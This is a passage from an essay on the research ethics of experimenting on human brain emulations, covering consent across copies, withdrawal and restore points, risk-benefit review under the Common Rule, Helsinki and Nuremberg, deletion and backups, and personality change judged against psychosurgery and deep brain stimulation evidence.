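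A laboratory could go further and copy a run just after it had agreed. All twenty copies would then remember consenting. Bostrom and Shulman warn of something similar on a larger scale, where an unusually compliant individual copies itself into an enormous exploited underclass because employers want compliance. Each copy could still withdraw, but the laboratory would have picked a group less likely to do so.

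The remedies differ in how well they protect a reluctant copy and in their drawbacks. These figures again assume q = 0.2 and a laboratory willing to make ten attempts.

| Remedy | Chance that the reluctant copy enters the study | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A first refusal binds later runs | 20% | A muddled explanation can exclude a copy that would have been willing |
| The laboratory logs every request | 89%, unless someone acts on the log | A board must read the log, and the laboratory can leave runs out |
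| Three separate runs must all agree | 0.8% | It excludes 27% of copies with q = 0.9, and starts runs only to question them |
| An outside body holds the restore points | 20%, if it refuses restarts | Recovery from a crash is slower, and another party could leak the scan |

Treating a copy's first refusal as binding is probably the best basis for consent. The Common Rule gives similar force to a refusal of broad consent. The refusal should apply to runs restarted from that copy's saved states, but not to the donor's other copies. If one refusal bound all twenty copies, the chance of no refusal would be only 12 percent even if each copy were 90 percent likely to agree, and hardly any study could start.

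The rule needs a limit on replacements, or the laboratory could retire a copy that refused and start a twenty-first from the original scan. A copy that refuses should still count toward the number allowed in the study. It could raise the matter again itself, since people change their minds. The laboratory should be able to restart after a computer failure if it records the reason before it hears the copy's answer.

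None of this works without a log, because otherwise nobody outside the laboratory could know that the emulation had refused. For the cognitive digital twins described earlier, Bonagiri and colleagues propose that emergency exceptions to consent be narrow, logged, justified and open to review, and restarts could reasonably follow the same rule. A transcript takes up almost no space compared with a restore point of a petabyte or more. But a log kept by the laboratory contains only what the laboratory chose to record, which is the main argument for having someone else hold the restore points.

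### Stopping partway through

Point 9 of the Nuremberg Code lets subjects stop only once continuing seems impossible to them, so boredom or second thoughts aren't enough. The Declaration of Helsinki lets participants leave at any time and for any reason without reprisal, and the Common Rule lets them do so without penalty. Over 1,500 days of tests, a copy that could carry on but was sick of them would have a right to leave under the two later texts, but arguably not under Nuremberg.

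The right to stop is of little use to a copy running at about 50 times human speed if a technician has to carry out the request. If the technician takes ten minutes to respond, the copy experiences a wait of more than eight hours. If it asks at the start of an eight-hour night with nobody on duty, the wait is nearly 17 days. The copy therefore needs its own control that pauses the run at once.

Stopping the study doesn't undo what has already happened. Shuster recounts that Andrew Ivy conceded at the Doctors' Trial that the right to withdraw may not always exist, as in malaria experiments whose subjects were already infected. A copy with an edited memory is in a similar position. The laboratory could restore it from a version saved before the edit, but a copy that withdrew on subjective day 600 would lose everything it had experienced since the edit. The laboratory could instead try to reverse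 the edit in the copy's present state, which would keep those memories but might not work, because the rest of the emulated brain would have adapted. The copy should choose between these options, and the laboratory should tell it at the start which of them it can offer.

Withdrawal also has to cover restore points. Otherwise the laboratory could release a copy that objected on Friday and continue with a restore point saved on Thursday. Sharing restore points between laboratories makes this harder to prevent. Feygin and colleagues note that donors to the Human Genome Project couldn't withdraw their sequences from its public database, and a copy would have as little control over a restore point held by another laboratory.

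### After a copy withdraws

Pausing is the right immediate response when a copy withdraws, since it ends whatever the copy objects to and leaves every other option open. It is less convincing as a permanent response, because for the copy a pause with no restart date is little different from deletion. A copy that knew this would be choosing between staying in the study and not running at all. A laboratory could reply that the Common Rule protects only benefits to which the subject is "otherwise entitled", and that nobody is entitled to running time. That may be legally correct, but it would make the freedom to withdraw nearly worthless.

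Deletion has a precedent in research on simulated people. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) describes a study that built AI models from interviews, let participants withdraw even after finishing, and promised to honour requests for data removal for 25 years. Bonagiri and colleagues likewise want operators to retire unwanted digital twins. These rules protect the person being modelled. In an emulation study, however, deleting the data also deletes the participant. A laboratory shouldn't treat a request to leave as a request for deletion, whether or not deletion amounts to death. An emulation that wants to be deleted should make a separate request and have time to reconsider.

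The last option is to let the copy go on living outside the study. At the running costs given earlier, this would cost about 14 to 58 million dollars a month for each copy. If cost falls in proportion to speed, running the copy at a tenth of the speed would cut this by nine tenths, but the copy would then fall behind everyone it knew. The laboratory might also pause the copy until computing is cheaper. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving the states of early AI systems so that they can be compensated later. The laboratory could make a similar promise to a withdrawn copy, preferably with a third party holding the money.

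An emulation could consent more freely if it had more than one possible host. Chomanski uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which one party is vulnerable to another when it needs something that only the other can provide and is free to withhold. Chomanski adds that the vulnerability shrinks as the number of independent providers grows. An emulation that could move to another laboratory would have less reason to stay in a study it disliked.

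The Declaration of Helsinki requires sponsors and researchers to arrange post-trial provisions before a clinical trial begins, for participants who still need an intervention that the trial has found beneficial and reasonably safe. They must also describe these arrangements when they ask for consent. Read literally, this requirement gives the copies very little. The example study tests a memory edit, so there is no beneficial intervention to continue unless the edit helps. Running the copy does not count as one, because it is a condition of the experiment rather than a treatment under test.

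However, the World Medical Association says that readers should apply each paragraph of the Declaration in light of the others. Another paragraph requires treatment and compensation for participants harmed by the research. A laboratory can't treat a copy without running it, so it would owe any copy damaged by the edit at least some running time. An unharmed control copy would get nothing from either provision.

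The Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Belmont Report did not need to include a duty to keep participants alive after a study, because human participants carry on living without the researchers' help. For emulations, a review board would have to add that duty and ask for the money before the laboratory starts the first copy. If the laboratory could fund life after the study for only ten copies, the board could reasonably approve ten instead of 200.

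## Weighing risks and benefits when a subject can be restored or deleted

An ethics board could refuse to approve the example study even if all 200 copies agreed to it and the laboratory had paid for their lives afterwards. The board must also find that the risks are reasonable. Restore points complicate that judgment, because a laboratory can undo an injury by deleting the injured copy and starting an earlier version.

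### How a board weighs risk

Section 46.111 of the Common Rule sets the conditions for approving research. According to *Criteria for IRB approval of research* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, researchers must minimise risks, keep them reasonable in relation to benefits, select subjects fairly, and seek and document consent. Where appropriate, they must also monitor the data for safety and protect privacy. Penn IRB's *Criteria for IRB Approval of Research* (2023) pairs the section with the Food and Drug Administration's equivalent, so drug trials face much the same test.

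A board compares the risks with any benefit to the subjects and with the importance of the knowledge the research may produce. It counts only the risks and benefits that the research itself adds. If a cancer patient in a trial would have had chemotherapy anyway, the board leaves out the chemotherapy's side effects. It also ignores the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge.

Both exclusions have odd results for emulations. A copy in the example study has no life outside it, so everything unpleasant in its 1,500 days is a research risk, even for the controls. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* raises the possibility that virtual environments will be too boring. In a human trial, the board would not count a subject's boredom at home, but here it would have to. But if companies learned from the study how to make emulated workers forget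 their grievances, the board would have to ignore that.

Under component analysis, which the bioethicist Charles Weijer helped to develop, the review board judges each procedure in a study by its own purpose, so the benefits of one procedure cannot justify the risks of another. A procedure meant to help the subject must be about as good for them as accepted treatment. A procedure meant only to produce knowledge must carry as little risk as sound design allows, and the knowledge must be worth that risk.

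| Procedure in the example study | Purpose | Benefit to the copy | Likely finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory tests | Knowledge | None | Acceptable, since the risk is small |
| Memory edit | Knowledge | None expected | Acceptable only if the knowledge is worth four years of impairment |
| 1,500 days in a virtual home | Time for effects to appear | None | The laboratory must show why a shorter run wouldn't do |
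| Repairing a copy in distress | Treatment | Relief | Acceptable if nobody knows a better repair |
| Deletion on day 30 | Saving money | None | Unacceptable if deletion harms the copy |

If the effects of the edit were clear after 100 subjective days, which is two calendar days, the other 1,400 subjective days would expose the copies to unnecessary risk. The laboratory also could not offset the edit's risks by adding a pleasant virtual holiday. The bioethicists David Wendler and Franklin Miller object that one procedure can have several purposes, and would compare each procedure's risks and benefits regardless of its purpose. Their method would probably give the same results here, because neither the edit nor the deletion benefits the copy.

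### Deletion when a backup exists

Weighing the risks and benefits of deletion depends on whether deleting a copy harms it when it can be restored. Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and always ends experience and identity irreversibly. He thinks emulations could have "partial deaths that do not seem as bad", such as being destroyed and then restored without their memories since the last backup.

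How much of its life a copy loses in a partial death depends on the age of the backup. A copy that runs at 50 times normal speed and is saved once a day can lose up to 50 subjective days. To limit the loss to about one subjective day, the laboratory would have to save the copy about every 29 minutes. If each restore point is 1 to 3 petabytes, that means writing roughly 0.6 to 1.7 terabytes per second for each copy, unless the laboratory saves only what has changed.

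In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that deleting an emulation when other copies exist "seems at worst like property damage", since someone can restore it. He conjectures that nobody can back up a biological brain, because physics forbids exact copying of some quantum states that may matter to its function. That would give people a reason to treat emulations differently without first settling whether they are conscious. But his argument works only while a copy is identical to its backup. After four subjective years, the donor's other nineteen copies have diverged from the deleted one, so none of them can serve as its backup.

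In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, a conscious AI who dies in a parachuting accident in August. A new Shriya, restored from a March backup, feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August. Losing five months resembles amnesia. If her last backup were from age five, the loss would be much more like death, so Schwitzgebel asks whether death might be a matter of degree.

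Calling even the short gap amnesia is problematic. Suppose that on subjective day 600 the laboratory starts the copy's day-599 restore point on a second machine, and deletes the original copy an hour later. The original copy, having watched its replacement run, could reasonably think it was about to die. If the laboratory had deleted the original copy first and started the replacement an hour later, people would be more inclined to say that the copy had lost a day. It is hard to see why the order should matter so much, so the two deletions are probably about equally bad. This doesn't show how bad they are, but someone who agrees with Parfit that psychological continuity is what matters would say that neither is much worse than forgetting a day.

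A board can assess much of the risk without deciding whether a restored copy has survived. A restore point is no use to the copy if nobody ever starts it, so a board should treat deletion as death unless the laboratory has a firm commitment, and the money, to restart the copy. If the restart is certain, the loss depends mainly on how much time passed between the restore point and the deletion. A copy that regards restoration as death should be free to refuse any procedure that relies on it.

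Backups also create duties. Schwitzgebel thinks someone who secretly deletes Shriya's backup has wronged her even if she never needs it, because she was at greater risk in the meantime. Bradley and Saad point out that saving backups may reduce wrongful destruction only by increasing wrongful creation, and that someone must make sure nobody eventually destroys the backups. A laboratory that saved all 200 copies every subjective day would have 300,000 restore points by the end of the study. It could keep only the latest backup of each copy, but then a fault that went unnoticed for two subjective days would already be in the backup.

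### Whether restoration cancels suffering

*an ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, a forum post, describes five cases. In the first, someone scans John Smith's brain, tortures him, and then restores his body and mind as though nothing had happened. In the second, a computer repeatedly simulates ten seconds of the torture. The author is fairly sure that the first case is morally problematic and the last is innocuous, but can't find a clear line between them.

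The case of Smith himself seems easy, because he was in pain at the time. It helps to divide the harm of a painful experiment into two parts:

total harm = harm during the experiment + harm afterwards

Restoring an emulation to a saved state can remove the fear, nightmares and lasting damage that follow an experiment, which is a real benefit to the copy that carries on. It can't undo the suffering during the experiment itself. Parfit describes a hospital patient who wakes up unsure whether he had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday, which the doctors then made him forget, or will have one hour of it later today. Most people in his place would hope for the ten hours, because those would be over. But they would still be hoping that something terrible had happened to them, and a board that reviews a study in advance has no reason to discount suffering because the subject will later forget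 it.

Restoring a subject can increase the total suffering in a study. If an experiment causes an hour of severe pain and the laboratory runs it 100 times from the same restore point, the runs cause 100 hours of pain, although the copy that leaves the laboratory remembers at most one of them. The researchers may also overlook this pain, because the subject they meet at the start of each run shows no effects of the earlier ones. A review board should therefore count the suffering in every run, including runs that the laboratory discards.

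### Nuremberg's point 5

Point 5 of the Nuremberg Code forbids experiments that researchers have prior reason to expect will kill or disable the subject. How much this restricts research on brain emulations depends heavily on whether deleting an emulation and then restarting it counts as killing or disabling it.

| If deletion and restart amount to | The copy loses | Effect of point 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
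| Death | The rest of its life | It forbids any study that plans to do this |
| Memory loss | Time since the restore point | It allows short gaps, and probably forbids gaps of years as disabling |
| No harm | Nothing that matters | It sets no limit on deletion |

Treating every restart as death would, awkwardly, bar a study from planning to reverse a failed edit by restoring the copy from the day before, even if the copy wanted this. The no-harm view is worse, because it would let a laboratory repeatedly test lethal simulated overdoses, subject only to the Code's separate rule against unnecessary suffering. Treating a restart as memory loss seems the most workable basis for point 5, provided that a restart is guaranteed. If the laboratory deletes the copies on day 30 and never restarts them, the study fails point 5 on any view that treats permanent deletion as death. Calling the deletion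 housekeeping after the experiment would not change this, because the laboratory planned it from the start.

A memory edit can breach the Nuremberg Code's ban on disabling injury (point 5) even if no copy is deleted. A copy that could no longer follow an ordinary conversation would be disabled, and the Code makes no exception for injuries that researchers can later reverse. A small edit that made long lists harder to remember would probably not breach the ban.

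The Nuremberg Code suggests a possible exception for experiments in which the physicians are also subjects. Hanley, Bains and Church (2018), in *Review of Scientific Self-Experimentation*, argue that self-experimentation faces no ethical barrier, because when the investigator is the subject, there is nobody else to protect. A scientist who scanned herself and experimented on her copy could not rely on this argument, since the copy would be somebody else to protect unless the two were the same person. But the copy would have her training and could experiment on itself.

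Sandberg describes an emulation that volunteers for a painful or lethal experiment, expecting the laboratory to delete the suffering copy and start a backup. According to Live Science, current views on self-experimentation rule this out because some things are never acceptable for science, though Sandberg notes that ideas about unacceptable risk have changed before. Painful experiments should be judged differently from quick, painless and lethal ones, because a backup does not reduce the pain. A willing emulation saved just before a painless lethal test would lose perhaps a minute of memory.

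### Daily life as a yardstick

The Common Rule treats risk as minimal when the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations, but it doesn't specify whose daily life is the standard. Boards may waive some consent requirements for minimal-risk studies and often review them faster.

If "daily life" in the definition of minimal risk means the copy's own daily life, the laboratory can set the standard. Restarting every copy each morning would make losing a day of memory part of ordinary life, so a study that erased a day of a copy's memory would carry minimal risk. Keeping the copies in a bleak virtual room would make almost any test look mild. The US health department's extra rules for research on prisoners avoid a similar problem by comparing the risk with the daily lives of healthy persons, so a violent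 prison doesn't raise the limit. Review boards could likewise compare the risk to an emulation with the daily life of an ordinary person outside the laboratory.

Some risks to an emulation have no human equivalent, so a board would have to compare their effects with those of familiar risks. Losing half an hour of memory may be no worse than what many patients experience around a general anaesthetic. Permanent loss is roughly comparable to accidental death. In a rich country, a person's chance of dying in an accident on an ordinary day is something like one in a million. If the board set the same limit per subjective day, each copy could face up to about a 0.15 percent risk of being destroyed beyond recovery over the study's 1,500 subjective days. Using calendar days instead would make the limit 50 times stricter. Subjective days seem fairer, because a copy experiences the study's benefits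 and harms for all 1,500 of them.

### The argument that the copy would not otherwise exist

A laboratory might say that a copy can't complain about the study, since without the study there would be no copy. This argument applies the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons*. He describes a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a baby now, giving it a bad start in life. If she waited, she would have a different child. So waiting would not have been better for the child she has now, and it is hard to say whom she has wronged.

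To make its case as strong as possible, the laboratory would edit the scan before the first start-up, so that no unedited version ever ran. It would then guarantee each copy fifty pleasant subjective years after the study. The argument would go as follows:

1. An act wrongs someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. Without this study, these copies would never have existed.
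3. Their lives, impairment included, are well worth living.
4. So the study leaves them no worse off and doesn't wrong them.

The argument doesn't apply to the example study as designed, because the laboratory starts the copies and asks for their consent before it edits half of them. By then each copy exists and would have a healthy working memory if the laboratory left it alone. The controls show roughly what the edited copies lost. Having created the copies doesn't excuse the laboratory for harming them, just as having conceived a child doesn't excuse parents for breaking the child's arm.

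The laboratory can get around this reply by editing the file just before start-up instead of just after, but a board would have good reason to treat the two alike. Parfit himself thought that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse to create the people whose lives will go less well, even though no particular person is worse off. Because the laboratory could have started healthy copies from the same scans, the impairment still counts against the study, and the laboratory has to justify it by what it will learn.

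The first premise is also doubtful. Bradley and Saad consider a company that defends its treatment of Emma this way, and they cite several philosophers against the defence. In James Woodward's example, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline has still wronged him. In Seana Shiffrin's example, a rich man who can't reach the people below him drops gold bars from an aircraft as gifts, and one bar breaks somebody's arm. Even if the gold is worth more to the injured man than a sound arm, he can still demand an apology and his medical costs. Bradley and Saad add that treating one person well can't make up for wronging another. Fifty pleasant years for one copy would do nothing for an earlier copy that the laboratory damaged and deleted while perfecting the edit.

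Chomanski imagines a genie who offers Balthasar a deal. The genie will turn a frozen embryo that would otherwise never develop into a child with good prospects, but will also implant a device that lets Balthasar change the child's personality or kill the child at any time. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for Balthasar to accept if everyone in his world reliably acts justly, but not if everyone is cruel. He is unsure about a world of ordinary people. The case doesn't refute the non-identity argument, because the child's life in the cruel world might not be worth living at all. But it shows why a laboratory can't just assume the third premise. Whether a copy's life will be worth living depends on what people with that much power over it will do, and a board would want evidence beyond the laboratory's assurance.

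A board shouldn't count a copy's existence as a benefit when it weighs risks and benefits. Boards already refuse to count payment as a benefit that offsets risk, because a big enough payment could then justify almost any injury. Counting existence would have the same effect, and the laboratory would provide existence to every subject automatically. The argument for counting it does have some force, because refusing to start a copy doesn't benefit the copy if it would have a good life and the study would do it no serious harm.

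### Emulations as substitutes for humans and animals

Many people hope emulations will replace other subjects. Bradley and Saad cite a 2024 paper on simulating the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease, which claims that virtual interventions, unlike those on human subjects, have no limitations. That claim is reasonable for a model of a few networks, but it would be false of an emulated patient who could feel the symptoms.

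William Russell and Rex Burch proposed the three principles usually applied to animal research in 1959. Replacement means using insentient material in place of conscious animals, reduction means using fewer animals, and refinement means causing them less distress. An emulation clearly counts as a replacement only if it feels nothing. Greely's *Human Brain Surrogates Research* describes the same dilemma for substitutes that laboratories already have, such as brain organoids and living human brain tissue kept outside the body. If these models become "too good", they may deserve some of the protections that made researchers look for substitutes.

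Even if Sandberg's principle of analogy gives an emulated mouse the same protections as a real one, emulation makes refinement easier. Sandberg suggested to Live Science that researchers could use virtual painkillers or leave the pain system out of the model. Leaving it out would not work for testing a painkiller, and Bradley and Saad warn that removing an emulation's capacity for pain could impair how it functions. Emulation also makes reduction easier. A laboratory can run the same saved state with and without a drug, so differences between individuals don't obscure the result and fewer subjects are needed.

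Any reduction in animal use would come late. Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* reports that Sandberg expects the earliest attempts to use animals such as pond snails and fruit flies, followed by vertebrates. If developing a reliable mouse emulation took A mice and each later study spared a mice, laboratories would need more than A / a studies to spare more mice than they had used. With 20,000 mice used in development and 50 spared per study, the threshold would be 400 studies, which a successful emulation could reach quickly. This calculation does not count harm to the emulated mice.

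Point 3 of the Nuremberg Code requires researchers to build on animal experiments before they turn to people. On Sandberg's principle, emulated people are already human subjects, so the animal work has to come before them too, and it would be a mistake for a laboratory to use them as a last check before testing on biological volunteers. It would be better to begin with emulated circuits, then use emulated animals under the rules for real ones, and only then ask for human volunteers, whether emulated or biological. An emulation with a recent restore point and a guaranteed restart might reasonably accept some painless risks that a biological volunteer should not.

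Tests on emulations would also fail to reveal many of the dangers of first trials in humans. In 2006 an experimental antibody, TGN1412, set off a violent immune reaction that caused organ failure in six healthy men in London. Monkeys had tolerated far higher doses. A brain emulation with a simple simulated body would have no immune system, so the laboratory could have given it the drug 200 times and found nothing wrong.

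## Risks to personality and values

Most of the harm an experiment could do to an emulation would be to its mind, including its character and what it cares about. Unlike the volunteers in the London trial, an emulation can't suffer organ failure. Ethics boards already consider psychological risks, usually alongside physical, social and economic ones, but the Common Rule gives them no method for deciding how much a personality has changed or whether the change is an injury. The closest thing to such a method came from a dispute over brain surgery in the 1970s.

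### Psychosurgery

Surgeons performed an estimated 40,000 lobotomies in the United States, most of them in the decade after 1945. The operation damaged the front of the brain to calm psychiatric patients, and new drugs had largely replaced it by the late 1950s. In the 1960s some surgeons began to make much smaller cuts, and critics warned that lobotomy was coming back. Congress requested an investigation by the commission that later wrote the Belmont Report. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published the commission's findings in *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research* (1977).

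The Commission defined psychosurgery by its purpose. An operation on healthy brain tissue counts if the surgeon wants to change the person's behaviour or emotions. An operation for Parkinson's disease doesn't count, even if it alters the patient's character. The working-memory edit doesn't clearly meet this definition, because memory is neither a behaviour nor an emotion. A laboratory could therefore say that the edit isn't psychosurgery, but the edit might change a copy's temper even if the researchers meant only to change its memory.

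Existing research was poor. The psychologist Elliot Valenstein found 152 articles that reported results, and 54 percent of them contained no information from objective tests. The Commission therefore paid for two studies by teams independent of the surgeons.

| | Hans-Lukas Teuber's team | Allan Mirsky's team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 34, all with small lesions in the cingulate region | 27, with four kinds of operation |
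| Comparison | 18 tested before and after surgery, 16 only after | 8 similar patients who had no operation |
| Improvement | 9 of 11 with pain, 5 of 7 with depression, mixed in the other 16 | 14 much better, 7 moderately better |
| Loss found | Learning a maze by touch, which usually recovered | Switching between rules in a card-sorting task |

Both teams interviewed friends or relatives and used psychiatric tests, but their safety tests mostly measured abilities such as intelligence, attention and memory. A patient who had become colder could have passed them all. A critic in *attempted revival of psychosurgery* also objected that the Commission got its favourable result by counting operations for pain, which were generally uncontroversial. Counting pain patients could explain part of Teuber's result, since they did best, but it does little to explain Mirsky's, because most of his patients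 had depressive or obsessive-compulsive illness. Teuber warned that the same operation might have different results in a healthy brain, and the copies in the example study would be healthy.

The Commission decided against banning psychosurgery. It wanted an ethics board to approve each operation only if the surgeon was competent, the patient was suitable and had consented, and there would be adequate testing before and after. A neurosurgeon, a psychiatrist, a neurologist and a psychologist would check the testing plan. The Commission would also have prohibited psychosurgery for any purpose except treating the individual patient, which would rule out the example study. But its recommendations never became a separate federal regulation, so a board today would weigh the edit under the general rules on risk.

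### Personality after deep brain stimulation

Most of the recent evidence comes from deep brain stimulation. Surgeons implant electrodes that send pulses into a small region of the brain, usually to relieve the movement symptoms of Parkinson's disease. The target lies close to circuits involved in emotion and motivation, so the pulses could plausibly alter personality. Early case reports described patients who no longer felt like themselves, and ethicists wrote a great deal about the danger. In 2018 Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found very few primary studies to support the claim that stimulation changes personality.

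The best study since then is probably *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). Before surgery, 52 patients each named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Many chose traits related to positive emotion, such as humour or optimism. Each patient and a care partner, usually a spouse, separately marked on a line how strongly the patient showed each characteristic, before surgery and again 6 and 12 months after it. Forty-nine pairs finished the study.

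Average ratings rose. At six months, 4 patients had dropped by at least one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) on something they had feared losing, and 23 had gained at least that much. The partners saw losses in 4 patients and gains in 21. The results are reassuring, although the study had no comparison group without surgery and took place at a single hospital.

*Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. Of 17 patients with stimulators, 12 said they had become less extraverted and 11 said they had become more neurotic (more prone to worry and low mood). Relatives saw increased neuroticism in 14 of the 17. Patients and relatives were both judging from memory, typically about four years after treatment began, and memories of what someone used to be like are unreliable.

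The study also included 15 patients who had no electrodes and received their medicine through a pump, and 10 of them said they had become less conscientious. The disease or the drugs may therefore explain much of the change in both groups. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* (Kubu, Ford and colleagues, 2019), a reply to Gilbert's review, had already pointed out that Parkinson's disease can itself change mood, personality and cognition. The drugs can also make patients impulsive, and cutting the dose after successful surgery can leave them apathetic.

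Results also depend on the test. Ineichen, Baumann-Vogel and Christen (2016), in *Deep Brain Stimulation*, describe two studies by the same researchers. One used a scale designed to detect personality change and found that 35 percent of patients had improved and another 35 percent had got worse. The other used a general temperament questionnaire and found no change. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, found the same pattern across the field. Broad traits rarely shifted, patients often became better able to pursue work, leisure and relationships, and interviews about self-image found both improvement and estrangement. The same problem arises with brain injury. *Personality change after traumatic brain injury* (2026) estimates that 29 percent of patients develop a personality disorder, but that 68 percent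 change in some broader sense, a figure it treats with caution.

Finally, patients and the people around them can disagree about whether a patient's personality has changed. In *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation motor and non-motor outcomes* (2023), patients, caregivers and clinicians gave similar personality ratings before deep brain stimulation surgery. Afterwards, the caregivers' and clinicians' ratings got significantly worse, while the patients' ratings did not. The patients may have lost some insight into themselves, or the families may have been reacting to the strain of caring for them, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

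### An assessment for the memory edit

A board could use these disputes to decide what to ask of a laboratory before the first edit.

| Question | What the laboratory would commit to |
| --- | --- |
| Which traits and values? | The three characteristics each copy most fears losing, a standard trait questionnaire, and a ranking of what the copy cares about |
| Who rates them? | The copy, an unedited copy of the same donor, someone who knew the donor well, and a psychologist from outside the laboratory |
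| Compared with what? | The copy's own scores just before the edit, and those of unedited copies on the same subjective day |
| How large a change counts? | One standard deviation on any measure, or less on a characteristic the copy named |
| Can the laboratory undo it? | A tested way to reverse the edit, and a statement of what the copy would forget |

An unedited copy would be unusually well informed when rating changes in an edited copy's personality, because it remembers the same childhood and the same marriage. Brain-surgery patients have never had a comparable rater. The unedited copy might be biased, however, since it would be looking at what could have happened to itself. The psychologist assessing the copies should not know which ones the laboratory has edited, though memory lapses during an interview would often reveal this.

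Those lapses could also make the tests unreliable. A copy that loses track of a long question may pick an answer at random and appear to have inconsistent values. The card-sorting task from Mirsky's study would be particularly misleading because it requires working memory, and a copy that kept forgetting the rule would seem to have become rigid. Short questions would help, as would watching what copies do, such as whether they keep a promise after a reminder.

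The timing of tests also matters. *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* (2021) describes personality changes that disappeared a few months after surgery and others that remained. Copies running at 50 times normal speed would live through six months in less than four calendar days, so a laboratory that tested them only at weekends could miss a long period of misery.

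A changed copy might not want the change reversed. In 2004 Dutch doctors described a man whose stimulator relieved his Parkinson's disease but made him manic. With the stimulator off, he was clear-headed but bedridden. The doctors asked him to choose while it was off, and he chose to have it turned back on and live in a psychiatric hospital. The directive that a copy writes on the day before the edit could likewise record which changes it would want the laboratory to undo. If the copy later refused the reversal and still understood the decision, the laboratory should respect the refusal, because forcing it back to its old character would alter it a second time without its consent.

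### What an unedited copy adds

Studies of human patients can only guess how someone would have developed without the operation. An emulation study can observe something close to it. Let B be the average score on some trait just before the edit, for all the copies of one donor. Let E be the later average for the edited copies and U the later average for the unedited ones. Then

E − B = (U − B) + (E − U)

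Edited copies can change because of both life in the laboratory and the edit itself, and comparing them with unedited copies separates the two effects. Suppose all the copies start at 60 on a scale of patience, and after 1,500 days the unedited copies average 50 and the edited ones 42. The edited copies have lost 18 points, 10 from life in the laboratory and 8 from the edit.

A laboratory would naturally report the difference of 8 between the groups, since that answers its research question. The board should count the full 18 that each edited copy lost and the 10 that each unedited copy lost, because the laboratory created the entire life that made them impatient. A study that embittered all 200 copies equally would show no difference between the groups.

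Even unedited copies of one donor drift apart, so a difference between edited and unedited copies may be due to chance. The laboratory could not keep every copy's inputs identical for long, because an edited copy would soon say something its unedited counterpart didn't, and the people it was talking to would answer differently. If the unedited copies' patience scores ranged from 30 to 70, an 8-point gap between the averages of two groups of ten could easily be due to chance. Using more copies would make the estimate more precise but expose more subjects to the study.

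The comparison also can't show which copies were harmed. If scores are normally distributed, about 16 percent of unedited copies will score at least one standard deviation below the unedited average. If 40 of the 100 edited copies score that low, the edit accounts for roughly 24 of them, but nobody can tell which 24. If the laboratory owed help only to copies it had provably injured, it would owe help to none of them, so the board should require it to offer help to all 40.

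A difference in personality also does not show that the change is bad. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* notes that doctors often regard a personality change as a side effect in a patient with a movement disorder, while a similar change may be part of recovery from obsessive-compulsive disorder. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* cites Matthis Synofzik and Thomas Schlaepfer for the stronger view that treatment has failed if a psychiatric patient's personality stays the same. An edited copy might become calmer because it could no longer hold several worries in mind at once. Its anxiety score would improve, but an unedited copy might think the edited one had become shallow.

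### The Emma case

The example study makes only one edit. In Bradley and Saad's story, a company makes millions of edits to Emma, an emulation it fools into thinking she has escaped. The company's main purpose is to change what Emma values, so the story is a hard test for any assessment of character, although it isn't a forecast. A board that reviewed the whole process might record the following.

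| What the company does | Harm to record |
| --- | --- |
| Averages thousands of brain scans and runs the result for the equivalent of several million years, until it thinks about as clearly as someone dreaming | Confusion, and perhaps distress that Emma can't report |
| Adjusts her by trial and error for another million years or so, until she is coherent | More of the same, and the deletion of earlier versions |
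| Offers her false chances to escape or attack, then erases her memory and adjusts her if she chooses wrongly | Deception, memory loss and altered goals |
| Resets her instead of letting her sleep or grow old | Loss of everything since the last reset |
| Links unwanted thoughts to stress, anxiety or fear until she stops having them | Suffering, and beliefs changed without consent |
| Puts her through exclusion, betrayal and bereavement, and adjusts her if her goals shift | Suffering, and loss of a normal reaction to mistreatment |
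| Gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values | Lasting damage to her ability to change her mind |
| Tests groups of copies for about 10 billion subjective years | The same harms many times over, under constant surveillance |
| Releases her for work, with special editions for armies and totalitarian states | Unpaid work she never freely accepted, and a risk of further abuse |

Bradley and Saad also say it wrongs the emulation to create her, confine her, stunt her abilities and leave her without a political voice. They add that a mind with such a strange history might suffer in ways humans can't imagine. Researchers wouldn't know to include these kinds of suffering in a questionnaire.

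A careless assessment would still pass Emma, because by the end she holds her values deeply and they feel authentic to her. If asked whether she minded what had happened, she would probably say no, and she would dislike thinking about the question. Bradley and Saad reject consent that rests on earlier deception and brainwashing. For the same reason, a board should distrust Emma's satisfaction as evidence that the process did her no harm.

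The choice of baseline matters even more. Suppose the company compares Emma after each adjustment with Emma just before it, and each adjustment makes her 0.1 standard deviations more obedient. No single adjustment comes near the threshold of one standard deviation, but 50 of them move her by five. The company therefore has to compare her with a fixed baseline. Emma has no single donor, so the earliest usable baseline is the state in which she first became coherent. The company could keep that version and ask her opinion of the current Emma. She would be a good judge of how far Emma had changed, but she would also be another person in the company's custody, and she might want to leave, as Emma did when the company first told her where she was.

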